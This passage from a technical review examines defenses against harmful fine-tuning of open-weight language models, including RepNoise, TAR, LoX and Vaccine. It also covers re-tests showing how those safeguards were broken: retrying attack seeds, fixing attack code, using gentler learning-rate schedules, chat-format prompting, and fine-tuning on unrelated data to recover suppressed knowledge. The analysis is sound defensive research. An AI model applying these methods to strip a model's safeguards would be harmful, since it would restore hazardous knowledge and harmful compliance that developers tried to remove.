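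In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same unevenness as a "narrow safety basin". They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to get an alignment direction. The model stayed safe over large moves along this direction but not along the direction of harmful training. The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, so they concluded that perpendicular changes endanger safety. That conclusion is too broad, because nearly every random direction is also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and random changes are mostly harmless. Only some perpendicular directions can be dangerous, and their method penalizes all of them without identifying which. This penalty is part of fine-tuning, so it works only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use it.

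### How developers widen the region

The most direct method is sharpness-aware training, which trains the model to do well under the worst small change to its weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a change of length at most $\rho$, and $L$ is the loss. Finding the exact worst change would take too long, so each training step approximates it with a single move in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The model then learns from the loss at that shifted point. This takes two passes through the model instead of one, and it protects against something between the worst change and an average one.

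Guo and colleagues tested an adaptive version of this method during fine-tuning on harmless data. It reduced the early loss of refusals, but the protection weakened as the amount of data grew.

Chen and colleagues proposed training against average changes instead. At each step, their optimizer, GO, adds random noise to the weights before computing the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \epsilon)\big]$$

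This is very close to training on the metric itself. They pre-trained small models of 127 million weights in several ways, fine-tuned them on new data, and measured how much worse they became at predicting the original web text. The experiment therefore measured general forgetting and did not test refusals. The table shows the loss on the original text at the highest noise level and at the greatest fine-tuning distance. Lower is better, and every model started between 3.0 and 3.3. Dropout here means adding random noise to a model's activations during training.

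| Training method | Random noise | Fine-tuning on web text | Fine-tuning on math | Fine-tuning on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| Sharpness-aware, weak | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| Sharpness-aware, strong | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Dropout, weak | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Dropout, strong | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

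GO did best in every column, which is evidence that a wider basin can reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues also describe a strict correspondence between resistance to noise and resistance to fine-tuning, but their results are inconsistent with this. Weak dropout made the model much more resistant to noise than ordinary training did, yet that model forgot the most in all three fine-tuning columns. A developer who chose between the two by noise resistance would have picked the model that forgot more. Weak sharpness-aware training also improved the noise result while making the fine-tuning results slightly worse.

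Other methods perturb the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than its weights. *Vaccine* (2024) does this during safety training. Each training step again takes two passes, according to *Targeted Vaccine* (2024). The first finds the shift in activations that would most increase the loss on safety examples, and the second trains the model to answer safely with that shift added at every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* perturbs only some layers, because storing the shifts for all of them takes a lot of memory.

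*Vaccine* found that its models' activations drifted less during later harmful fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which combines Vaccine with the Booster defense, argues that this training keeps the model safe in exactly the region that harmful fine-tuning would reach. That argument assumes the fine-tuning stays within the region, but the defense covers only limited shifts around the current activations, and an attacker can keep fine-tuning until the activations have moved farther.

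A third approach needs no further training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, start from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$. They keep its few strongest components, written $\operatorname{Proj}_k$, and add them to the weights again:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha \operatorname{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}})$$

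On a Llama-2 model that the researchers had safety-trained themselves, the method cut the attack success rate after harmless instruction tuning from 52% to 7%. It cut the rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 63% to 9%. It was less effective when the model was trained to adopt a fully obedient persona, cutting the rate from 84.3% to 42.3%. These are large gains, though longer attacks would be a harder test.

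Perin and colleagues credit the improvement to a flatter region, because their plots show the model moving out of a narrow valley. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning has more to undo, since LoX makes the strongest part of the safety update 2.25 times as large at the value of $\alpha$ they used. The experiment changed both the flatness of the region and the size of the update, so it doesn't show which one helped.

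It is also unclear whether those strongest components concern safety in particular. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined five Llama and Qwen models and found that the same directions amplified both useful and harmful learning. They then fine-tuned models on a mixture of math problems and harmful examples. When they removed the part of the update that lay along these directions, harmfulness and math ability fell together. This weakens the idea that LoX reinforces a separate part of the weights where safety is stored, though it doesn't cast doubt on the attack results for LoX.

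### A higher score offered as evidence

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) use VISAGE in place of a test of durability. Their method restores some of the safety a model has lost through harmless fine-tuning. It makes harmful answers less probable while limiting damage to performance on the new task, using estimates of how sharply the task loss curves in different directions.

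On a Qwen model, the repaired version had a VISAGE score of 56.1, compared with 32.1 for SaLoRA (a method that protects safety during fine-tuning), 28.8 for Vaccine and 21.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness to random noise and further adaptation.

Part of the VISAGE gap between the repaired model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one may reflect how safe each was before any noise was added. The ordinary model already gave harmful answers to 24.7% of requests, compared with 1.5% for the repaired model, and VISAGE includes points close to the starting weights. Starting safety can't explain much of the repaired model's gap from SaLoRA, which started at 3.4%, so the repaired model probably does tolerate random weight changes better.

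The other robustness test in the paper forced a repaired Llama-3.1 model to begin its responses with words that weren't a refusal. Attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% on the original model. The researchers also tested direct harmful requests, general abilities and learning from examples in the prompt. None of these tests fine-tunes the repaired model again, so VISAGE is the only evidence for the claim about further adaptation.

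### Does basin size limit the damage from any fine-tuning?

The best argument for widening the basin is a theorem that Chen and colleagues adapted from work on image classifiers. It covers every direction, including the worst, so it seems to answer the objection that random tests miss attacks. Let $p$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, averaged over random noise of size $\sigma$ in its weights. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance $r$, the average under the same noise satisfies

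$$p_{\text{after}} \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. One model's behavior can change abruptly when its weights move slightly, but an average over a cloud of noisy models can't. Moving the center of the cloud a short way leaves most of the old and new clouds overlapping. A larger $\sigma$ makes a wider cloud, so the same move does less damage.

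How much this guarantees depends on $r/\sigma$. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, Chen and colleagues found that $p$ was at least 0.9 with $\sigma = 0.003$. With these values, the formula gives the following guarantees.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed refusal rate under noise |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.004 | 48% |
| 0.01, the guaranteed radius that Chen and colleagues list | 2% |
| 0.071, their harmful fine-tuning run | effectively 0% |
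| 0.25, their smallest harmless instruction-tuning run | effectively 0% |

The bound therefore guarantees nothing useful at the size of any of the measured fine-tuning runs. To guarantee even a 50% refusal rate after the harmful run, the model would need to keep $p$ at 0.9 with $\sigma$ at about 0.055, which is about 18 times the measured $\sigma$. Noise of 0.006 reduced the same model's coding score to zero. Larger models have wider basins, but the basin of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model was only about twice as wide. An attacker could also cancel any such gain by training for longer, since doubling the distance the weights move doubles the $\sigma$ that the guarantee requires.

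A vacuous bound doesn't prove that the model is unsafe. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst direction, so it can usually move the weights much farther than the guaranteed distance without making the model unsafe. This argument is reasonable for accidental loss of safety but not for attacks, because their plots show refusals collapsing quickly along the direction of harmful training.

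Even a tight bound would not cover the model an attacker runs. The theorem concerns the average behavior of models with random noise added to their weights, but an attacker would run the fine-tuned weights without noise. Those weights could comply with every harmful request even if most of the noisy versions refused.

A developer could also raise $\sigma$ without making the model any harder to attack. Some layers of a language model feed into a normalization step, which cancels any change in the overall size of their output. Multiplying the weights of such a layer by ten leaves the model's answers the same but reduces the effect of fixed-size noise to a tenth. The measured basin gets wider in those weights, but an attacker can compensate by taking steps ten times as large. VISAGE avoids this problem by scaling its noise to the size of each layer's weights.

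Chen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too small for the guarantee to cover normal fine-tuning. They expect the guarantee to become more useful as models grow, because larger models have wider basins and fine-tuning may need to change their weights less. For models whose basins can't be made wide enough, they recommend adding other alignment techniques.

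## How does training against simulated attacks work, and what did its authors report?

RepNoise and TAR target harmful fine-tuning itself rather than widening the stable region. RepNoise tries to erase the internal information that harmful training would build on, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. Both papers report strong resistance to most of the attacks in their main tests, along with several attacks that still succeeded. The TAR paper also reports that a model trained with an earlier version of the method learned to raise the attacker's loss without stopping the attack.

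### How RepNoise removes harmful information

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and only routes around them, so that fine-tuning can recover them quickly. Their method minimizes a loss with three parts:

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

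The first term is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The middle term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. The last term is the prediction loss on harmful answers, which is subtracted so that training makes the model worse at predicting them. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

The noise term relies on a result from information theory. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the activations and $Y$ the output, and let $I$ measure how much one of them reveals about another. The output depends on the input only through the activations, so

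$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

If a model's activations on a harmful text were pure noise, its output couldn't depend on that text. But this describes the model at release, and an attacker will change it. Rosati and colleagues connect the released model to the changed one with a theorem about how easily training can reach a harmful model, though they simplify the underlying equation by leaving out randomness and setting one term to zero.

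In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model, with and without RepNoise, on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three attack strengths. A classifier rated the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Both active terms in the loss were necessary against the strongest of these attacks, where the score was 0.12 with the full loss, 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the ascent term.

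Qi and colleagues summarize the result by saying that the model still refuses over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. The original paper reports average harmfulness scores, not refusal rates. A model can also score low because its output no longer makes sense. Rosati and colleagues say this often explains the lowest scores in their tests on other models. When they asked one attacked Qwen model whether it was all right to steal corn from the roadside, it produced a garbled sentence about corn instead of a refusal.

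The defense only slightly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 46% to 45%, but it made the model more hesitant. The share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered in full fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because it more often mixed an answer with a refusal.

### How far the RepNoise results carry

For the main results, Rosati and colleagues trained the defense on the same examples that the attack used, which they call the best case for a defender. The defense also worked when they used separate examples for the defense and the attack. Even for categories of harm left out of the defense's training, scores after the attack were no higher than 0.14.

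All of those examples came from one dataset. When the researchers attacked with 100 questions from a different collection, the score rose to 0.74. After they added 230 other questions from that collection to the defense, the same attack produced a score of 0.01. To defend a model this way, a developer would need to know roughly what data the attacker will use. Protection against one kind of harmful training can also increase vulnerability to another. A model defended with harmful questions and answers scored 0.63 after a weak attack that taught it to write toxic text, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model.

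The results also depend heavily on how the researchers trained the defense. Making two passes over the defense data instead of one raised the score under the strongest main attack from 0.12 to 0.78. Two other random seeds gave 0.75 and 0.77. The paper's text describes one of those seeds as unusually resistant, but its table contradicts this. Rosati and colleagues searched a grid of 630 combinations of settings, and the search results they show are for the same attack. If they chose the final settings by those results, some of the main model's low score is probably a result of that selection.

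Tests with probes complicate the explanation of why RepNoise works. The researchers trained these simple classifiers to tell harmful answers from harmless ones by reading a model's activations. If the defense removed information about harmfulness, the probes should do worse on the defended model than on the original. They did significantly worse on an earlier version of the defended model, but on the version behind the main results their accuracy was only 0.003 lower, a difference that could be chance. Yet under the strongest main attack, where lower scores are better, a model with the earlier version's settings scored 0.65 and the later version scored 0.12. A developer who used the probes to choose the version that had removed more information would have chosen the weaker defense.

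Rosati and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They found that more aggressive fine-tuning could defeat the main model, with a score of 0.74, and they warn against treating RepNoise as a comprehensive defense.

### How TAR simulates the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mainly used TAR to suppress hazardous knowledge in a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights. The training has five steps:

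1. Add an initial safeguard, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward fixed random vectors.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps with a simulated attack, drawn from a small set.
3. At several points during that attack, measure how far the copy has recovered the hazardous knowledge, and calculate which change to the weights would reduce the recovery.
4. Calculate a second change that preserves the original model's general ability.
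5. Apply both changes to the original model, discard the copy and return to the second step, for 750 rounds in all.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ gives the weights after one of them. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still performs badly on the hazardous text $D_{\text{TR}}$. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and general ability. The second loss is

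$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\|_2^2\big]$$

Its first part is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text $x$. The second part keeps the model's activations $h_\theta(x)$ close to those of $\theta_{G_0}$, the model with only the initial safeguard.

TAR treats the attack as if it added a fixed change to the original weights, so it applies the adjustment that would have helped the attacked copy directly to the original. Calculating the exact effect of a change in the original weights would require tracing it through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much memory and computing power.

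Most of the method's robustness to fine-tuning attacks comes from training against simulated ones. In the paper's first version, a model with only the initial safeguard scored 27.3% on the biosecurity part of WMDP, close to chance, but averaged 59.4% after fine-tuning attacks. A model trained with the full method scored 24.0% before the attacks and averaged 31.3% after them. A developer who tested only the unattacked models would have seen little difference between them.

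### A loss that rewarded the wrong resistance

An attacker fine-tunes the model by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the correct next token. The obvious defense is to train the model to keep that loss high during an attack. Henderson and colleagues did this in an earlier defense for text classifiers, and Tamirisa and colleagues tried the same kind of loss in TAR. The attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low afterward, so an attacker could recover by continuing to fine-tune.

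An example with invented numbers shows why training would favor this. Suppose the defender averages the attacker's loss over four points in the attack. One model gives losses of 11, 11, 1 and 1, which average 6, and another gives 5 at every point. Training selects the first model because its average is higher. But an attacker keeps only the finished model, and the first model's final loss is 1, compared with 5 for the second.

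This is a Goodhart effect inside the training process. The goal was a model that stayed bad at hazardous tasks after an attack, and the measure was the attacker's loss over the simulated steps. Training raised the loss in the first few steps, where that was easiest, and left the later steps nearly unprotected. Tamirisa and colleagues could see this because they plotted the loss at each step, whereas an average over the whole attack would have hidden it.

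They replaced the attacker's loss with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is highest when every token $v$ is equally probable. For Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76. TAR trains the model so that its entropy on hazardous text is still high after the simulated attack. With this loss, the model eventually resisted for all 64 steps.

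The paper's evidence for why entropy works better is mostly experimental. One advantage is that entropy has a maximum, whereas cross-entropy can grow without limit and make training unstable. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers capped the cross-entropy in their comparison. Another difference is that a model must be unsure to have high entropy, whereas it can have high cross-entropy when it is confidently wrong.

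The new loss is still a proxy. Qi and colleagues later found a similar spike in the first steps of some attacks on a released TAR model, so the change may not have fully removed the original problem.

### TAR's reported results

The current version of the paper gives these results for hazardous knowledge. General knowledge is the MMLU score excluding the subjects related to each hazard.

| Domain | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
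|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

In biosecurity, the attacked TAR model scored on average 10 points above chance, compared with 45 for the undefended model. TAR also caused a large loss of general knowledge, which grew with the weight that training placed on resistance. Quadrupling that weight lowered the biosecurity score after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered the general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%.

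Tamirisa and colleagues point out that anyone can make a model tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with noise. SOPHON, a defense for image models that they adapted to language models for comparison, came close to this. After attack, it averaged 28.3% on biosecurity, lower and therefore better than TAR, but its general knowledge score was 27.2%, barely above guessing. A ranking based only on tamper resistance would still have put it first.

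TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. In this version, the tamper-resistance loss rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, and training ran for 100 rounds instead of 750. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmful conversations from a dataset not used in training and tested them with HarmBench.

| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning (average) |
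|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% |

The TAR model was 8.6 points safer after the attacks, a gain that Qi and colleagues call marginal. Before the attacks, it was more than twice as likely to comply. Its score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The paper reports one figure as 61.7% in its text and 63.9% in its table.

By the end of training, the score on the training measure was almost perfect, with the attacked copies preferring the refusal in nearly every pair throughout the simulated attack. After a real attack, the model still fulfilled nearly two-thirds of harmful requests. The results could differ because the simulated and real attacks used different data and ran for different lengths, and because preferring one written answer to another isn't the same as refusing a request.

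### A test set that grew with the defense

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 28 attacks. They chose many of these early on and added others that they found could break intermediate versions of TAR. They then changed TAR to withstand some of the added attacks.

The clearest case is an attack that switches its training data partway through. At first, this attack brought the biosecurity score back to 63.9%, and the average over all attacks was 50.2%. The researchers then added a 64-step version of it to the simulated attacks and trained the model again. Afterward, the attack reached only 24.7%, and the average fell to 31.3%. The change evidently helped against other attacks too, since improvement against one kind of attack could hardly have lowered the average that much alone.

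Finding and fixing weaknesses is sensible engineering, but it also tunes the defense to the test used to evaluate it. None of the simulated attacks used LoRA, and both LoRA attacks on the list still broke the safeguard. The researchers expected that future work could easily fix this with another patch. That may be true, but a patch for LoRA wouldn't show how the model responds to other unfamiliar attacks.

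They also proposed measuring progress by the number and strength of attacks that a defense withstands. That measure depends on which attacks the list's writers include. The current version lists 26 biosecurity attacks, of which 24 change all the weights and two use LoRA. A model that withstood the 24 but failed against the two would pass 92% of the tests, yet an attacker could choose LoRA every time. A developer could also raise the percentage by adding variations of attacks that already fail. Averaging scores over attacks has the same weakness.

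### From "thousands" of steps to "hundreds"

Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) published the TAR paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The abstract of the first version said that attackers couldn't remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version says "hundreds" of steps, and its listed attacks on hazardous knowledge run for 500.

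The model also changed between versions. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's authors found biology text in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities, removed it and released a new model. The average biosecurity score after attack is 31.3% in the first version and 35.2% in the current one, but the attacks also differ, so these averages don't show which model is more durable. The newer claim is about ten times narrower, so citations of TAR's resistance are unclear unless they specify the version.

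Tamirisa and colleagues argue that even partial resistance matters, because some researchers had thought the problem intractable and no earlier method had given substantial protection. In the first version, simulating 64 attack steps kept the attacker's loss high throughout one 1,000-step attack, and simulating longer attacks extended the protection. The defended model could still learn harmless material. Fine-tuning it on economics raised its economics score from 56.7% to 64.2% without restoring its biosecurity knowledge.

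These results are evidence that attackers can be slowed down. Whether the approach can produce a durable safeguard depends partly on what each new patch protects against. TAR's main patch seems to have helped against several kinds of attack, whereas RepNoise needed examples of the kind of data the attacker used.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested only attacks that fine-tune the model on example answers or text, and they say that other ways of changing a model need separate tests. They also expect larger models to require more efficient training methods. They think that even a successful safeguard only raises the attacker's initial costs and will eventually fail, and that a developer can't recall the weights when it does.

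## What happened when other researchers tested those defenses?

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues reported breaking both TAR and RepNoise with fine-tuning attacks much like those in the original papers. Some of their attacks differed from the originals only in the random order of the training data. They also found that both defenses hid harmful knowledge without removing it, and that TAR damaged the model in ways the original scores did not show.

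The researchers, who worked at Princeton and Google, chose these two defenses because both papers clearly described the attacker that the defense was meant to stop. They attacked the models that the original authors had released, using only fine-tuning, the one kind of tampering that both papers claimed their defenses could resist. They mostly kept to attack strengths that the RepNoise paper had covered. For TAR, they tested the biosecurity safeguard. TAR's authors had released a second model to correct an error in the first, and at their request the researchers mainly used the second. The attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, well within the 5,000 that the first version of the TAR paper claimed the defense could withstand, but twice as long as the attacks in the current version.

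### Repeating the same attack

Fine-tuning usually shuffles the training examples into a random order set by a number called the seed. Changing the seed gives a slightly different attack with the same data and settings. The RepNoise code turned this shuffling off and always chose the model's most probable next token, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores this way, then turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 model after the same attack.

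They also repeated three attacks from the TAR paper. The paper reported that two failed completely and the third raised the model's WMDP biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. The best of five runs of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score of about 70%. The published numbers fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine results, but an attacker could do much better by trying again.

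If one run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an attack works 30% of the time. A developer who tries it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. The attacker can test each result and keep the best one.

In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found similar inconsistency. A model protected with TAR resisted tampering better than one with no safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because one successful attack is enough to produce a model that people can misuse.

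Some variation between random seeds is normal in any fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on the same ordinary instruction data, its final harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. That was their most extreme case, and the model became much less safe with every seed. With TAR, by contrast, the seed could determine whether an attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge or almost none.

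A bug had helped hide this variation. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a software library was overriding the seeds they had set, so their test attacks shuffled the data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during TAR's training. This made the test easier than they had intended, though it is unclear from their account how much it raised TAR's original results. After fixing the bug, they too saw resistance vary between runs at 1,000 steps, although it stayed consistent for the first 500 steps in nearly all the attacks they tried.

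### Using better attack code

The RepNoise tests had also used a weak attack. Training programs pad short examples with filler tokens so that all examples in a batch have the same length. The RepNoise code trained the model to predict this filler and the user's question as well as the harmful answer, so some of the training went toward predicting text that an attacker doesn't need.

Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used Hugging Face training library and computed the loss only on the answers. These attacks succeeded more consistently and left the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. The training code wasn't the only change from the original tests, because the new tests also chose the model's words partly at random. But the undefended model was tested the same way, so the comparison between the two models is fair.

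About three-quarters of the items in the original RepNoise test set also appeared in the data used to train the defense and carry out the attack. Qi and colleagues built new attack and test sets from the same family of datasets that shared no items with each other or with the defense's training data. RepNoise still did no better than the undefended model. The overlap made the original test less reliable, but it doesn't explain the defense's failure in the re-tests.

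The standard library made attacks on TAR more reliable too. The researchers then changed the training schedule, which controls the size of the updates at each stage. One of the original TAR attacks worked in some runs and failed in others. A version with a more gradual start and finish consistently recovered most of the model's biosecurity score. The researchers estimated that it needed no more computing power than the original.

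### Why steadier training worked

To find out why the schedule mattered, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at each step. In the original attacks, the loss shot up almost immediately because the first gradients, which determine the direction and size of changes to the weights, were extremely large. The researchers suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that they broke the model. With the steadier schedule, most of the spike disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero. Much of TAR's protection therefore seems to have come from making the early steps of an attack unstable.

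The researchers didn't test every step of this explanation separately. The new schedule changed both the beginning and the end of training, and they inferred how the large gradients caused damage. But several details in the TAR paper fit their explanation.

- **The simulated attacks all started abruptly.** None of the six attacks used to train the biosecurity safeguard had a gradual start. A defense that merely disrupted abrupt attacks could therefore do well in training.
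- **Some gentler attacks worked better.** In the current paper, two full fine-tuning attacks that made unusually small updates raised biosecurity accuracy to 60% and 61%. Similar attacks with larger updates left it at about 25%. If the knowledge were gone, gentler training on the same data should not recover more of it.
- **The failed attacks damaged the whole model.** Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps the hazardous-knowledge score low after an attack, the general-knowledge score is low too. A model that has stopped working will do badly on a biosecurity test whatever its weights still contain.

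The TAR paper describes the defense as making the attacker's loss level off at a high value. In one of the paper's 1,000-step attacks, the loss never fell below 7. For roughly the first 200 steps, the model gave nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is what TAR's training had rewarded. The plots are good evidence that the training worked as designed. However, a model that assigns equal probability to every token produces noise, so the plots are also consistent with the attack having broken the model.

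Tamirisa and colleagues consider the loss of general ability acceptable, because an attacker has to keep the model useful and a defender doesn't. This reasoning holds if the attacker gives up, but the re-tests show that an attacker can start again with steadier training. This loss could also affect honest users. The TAR paper warns that people who fine-tune the model for harmless purposes must keep hazardous text out of their data, or the model may perform poorly.

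A similar problem appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels slightly, and can use gradients to find changes that work. Some defenses made these gradients useless but left the classifier just as easy to fool, so attackers who searched another way still succeeded. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues called this problem "obfuscated gradients" and said it gives a false sense of security. Qi and colleagues cite that paper and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, which examined attacks designed for particular defenses, as warnings for work on open-weight models. TAR's early gradients were too large rather than hidden, but the usual attack likewise often failed even though the underlying weakness remained.

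### Asking the questions in another format

The first TAR model revealed some of its suppressed knowledge without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test gives the model four options per question and counts the letter it rates most probable as its answer. The first TAR model scored 24%, about what guessing would produce. Qi and colleagues then asked the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format. The model usually replied in free text, so they had human readers and OpenAI's GPT-4o work out which option it had chosen, and they counted unclear replies as wrong. Its accuracy was above 45% whether humans or GPT-4o judged the replies.

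The researchers also kept the standard scoring and changed only the format. The start marker in the table is a special token that signals to the model where a text begins.

| Question format | Undefended model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Standard with start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat with start marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

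Adding one token to the standard format raised the first TAR model's score by almost 16 points. The undefended model did worse in the chat format, probably because a chat reply often begins with a word instead of an answer letter. In that format, reading the whole reply is therefore a better test of what a model knows.

The leak came from the biology text in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced the problem on October 14, 2024, in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance*. The data contained a significant amount of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress, so the training was trying to preserve and suppress the same knowledge. The contaminated part consisted of example instructions and answers, which may be why the knowledge was easier to reach in a chat.

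The TAR team trained the second model on cleaned data with the same method and settings. Its score stayed close to 25% in all four formats, which is strong evidence that the contamination had caused the leak. But the first model had the lower and apparently safer score on the standard test, 24.0% compared with 28.1%, so a developer who chose between them by that score would have released the model that leaked.

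### Hidden knowledge

The second TAR model no longer leaked its knowledge in a chat, but fine-tuning could still bring that knowledge back. To test whether TAR and RepNoise had removed anything, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended models on data that shouldn't have taught them what the defenses were meant to suppress.

To test RepNoise, the researchers used two sets of 100 examples with no harmful questions or answers. One set changed the model's persona, and the other came from an ordinary instruction dataset. An earlier study had selected those instruction examples because they tended to weaken safety training, so they weren't a typical sample of harmless data. Each set restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions.

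To test TAR, the researchers trained the model on the biology-related text that the defense was supposed to leave alone. This restored most of the model's biosecurity score, whether they used TAR's own code or the standard library.

The reasoning behind the test can be written as an inequality. Let $K$ be the suppressed knowledge, $\theta$ the released weights and $\theta'$ the weights after fine-tuning. If the new data add no information about $K$, then

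$$I(K;\theta') \le I(K;\theta)$$

where $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about the knowledge. Fine-tuning can make existing knowledge easier to use, but it can't supply facts that are in neither the weights nor the data. If the model can answer the questions afterward, the released weights must already have contained at least some of what it needed.

The conclusion depends on the new data being unrelated. That is easy to accept for RepNoise but less certain for TAR, because a language model had sorted the biology text into material to suppress and material to preserve, and it may have put some relevant passages in the wrong group. Sorting errors are a less likely explanation for the whole recovery, though, because in some runs training on biology text also raised the TAR model's scores on chemical security and cybersecurity. Biology text is unlikely to teach a model cybersecurity,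 so the training probably restored abilities the model already had.

Two attacks in the TAR paper had used the same preserved text, and both left biosecurity accuracy at 24%. Those attacks were shorter and started abruptly. A failed attack is thus poor evidence that knowledge is gone, even when the attacker uses suitable data, so Qi and colleagues advise researchers to use caution in saying that a model has "unlearned" something.

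### Damage that the original scores missed

The TAR paper mainly used MMLU to measure how much the hazardous-knowledge safeguard reduced the model's general performance. Qi and colleagues used a wider range of tests. Higher scores are better in the first six rows of the table, and lower scores are safer in the last two.

| Test | What it measures | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
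|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math problems | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH | Harder math problems | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful and informative answers | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests fulfilled | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
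| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests fulfilled | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

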